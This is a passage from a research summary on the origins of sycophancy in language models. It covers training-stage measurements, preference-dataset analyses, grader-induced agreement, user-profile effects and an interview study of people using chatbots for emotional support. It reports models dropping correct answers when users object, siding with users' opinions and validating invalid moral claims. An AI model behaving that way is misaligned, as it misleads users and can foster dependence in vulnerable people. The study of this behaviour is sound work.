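*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers (instruction tuning), and then trains on comparisons. The table gives scores on three tests, averaged across the three models.

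| Behaviour tested | Text prediction only | After instruction tuning | After comparisons | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Affirms the user when giving personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Training on comparisons raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other five, it lowered sycophancy or left it unchanged. The largest rise late in training was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions. It came after the training on comparisons, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check. This suggests that a model can become sycophantic without learning it from comparisons.

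Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers and scored the training data by how strongly it produced that pattern. The instruction-tuning examples scored about as high as the comparisons in two of the three models, and there were 7 to 43 times as many examples as comparisons. But the number of examples is a weak measure of their influence, and in all three models the preferred answers in the comparisons scored higher than the rejected ones. Many of the instruction-tuning examples also came from larger commercial models trained on human preferences, so the small models could have picked up the effects of comparisons by imitating the larger ones, as the researchers acknowledge.

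*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined the comparisons themselves. It counts agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction or resistance, since a model should agree with a user who is right. A language model graded how far the answers in three datasets validated the user, and its grades matched human labels on about 92% of test cases. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

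| Claims | HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The researchers call the overall preference weak and say it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This pattern holds in the first dataset, but Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims more than agreement with valid factual ones. Their votes are the closest of the three datasets to live user approval, so they give some support to the view that training on user reactions is riskier than training on careful annotators' choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that Myra Cheng and others found that preferred answers were more sycophantic in four datasets, again by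 small margins.

A small margin in the data can have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in Chatbot Arena, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.36. Suppose a language model gives an agreeable and a candid answer equally often, and the two answers differ in no other way. Training with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 would then make it give the agreeable answer 97% of the time. The checkpoints that Yang and colleagues tested show no such jump, perhaps because other qualities had a larger effect on the reward or because the models already agreed so readily.

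Sycophancy can also increase without any human choosing between answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade another model's answers using written instructions that emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the instructions emphasised the value and in 36.9% when they suppressed it. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Adding a one-paragraph user profile before the question, with no further training, had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, with a range of 0.3 to 21.4. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

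The two papers are therefore evidence against annotators' comparisons being the main origin of sycophancy, at least in small open models. They do not rule out user approval as a cause, because neither involved training a model on thumbs-up or hearts. The evidence for user approval as a cause is still OpenAI's account, the biases that Nie and colleagues found in thumbs-up data, and the simulations. Based on this evidence, user approval likely amplifies a tendency that earlier training had already produced.

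### What users say about validation

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 adults in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week for emotional support. All gave interviews, and eight also kept diaries for four weeks. Participants described benefits such as an immediate reply, a listener who didn't judge them, and help with putting feelings into words. They also described becoming dependent and receiving one-sided validation. Many kept using the chatbots even though they knew about these risks.

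The sample is small, and the researchers chose it for variety, so it can't show how common these experiences are. But it gives reasons to distrust continued use as a measure of preference. Some participants had stopped therapy because of the cost, and others did not want to burden their friends. One said they wished a bot were not their main way of talking through their feelings. People in that position may keep using a chatbot even if they would prefer one that disagreed with them more often.
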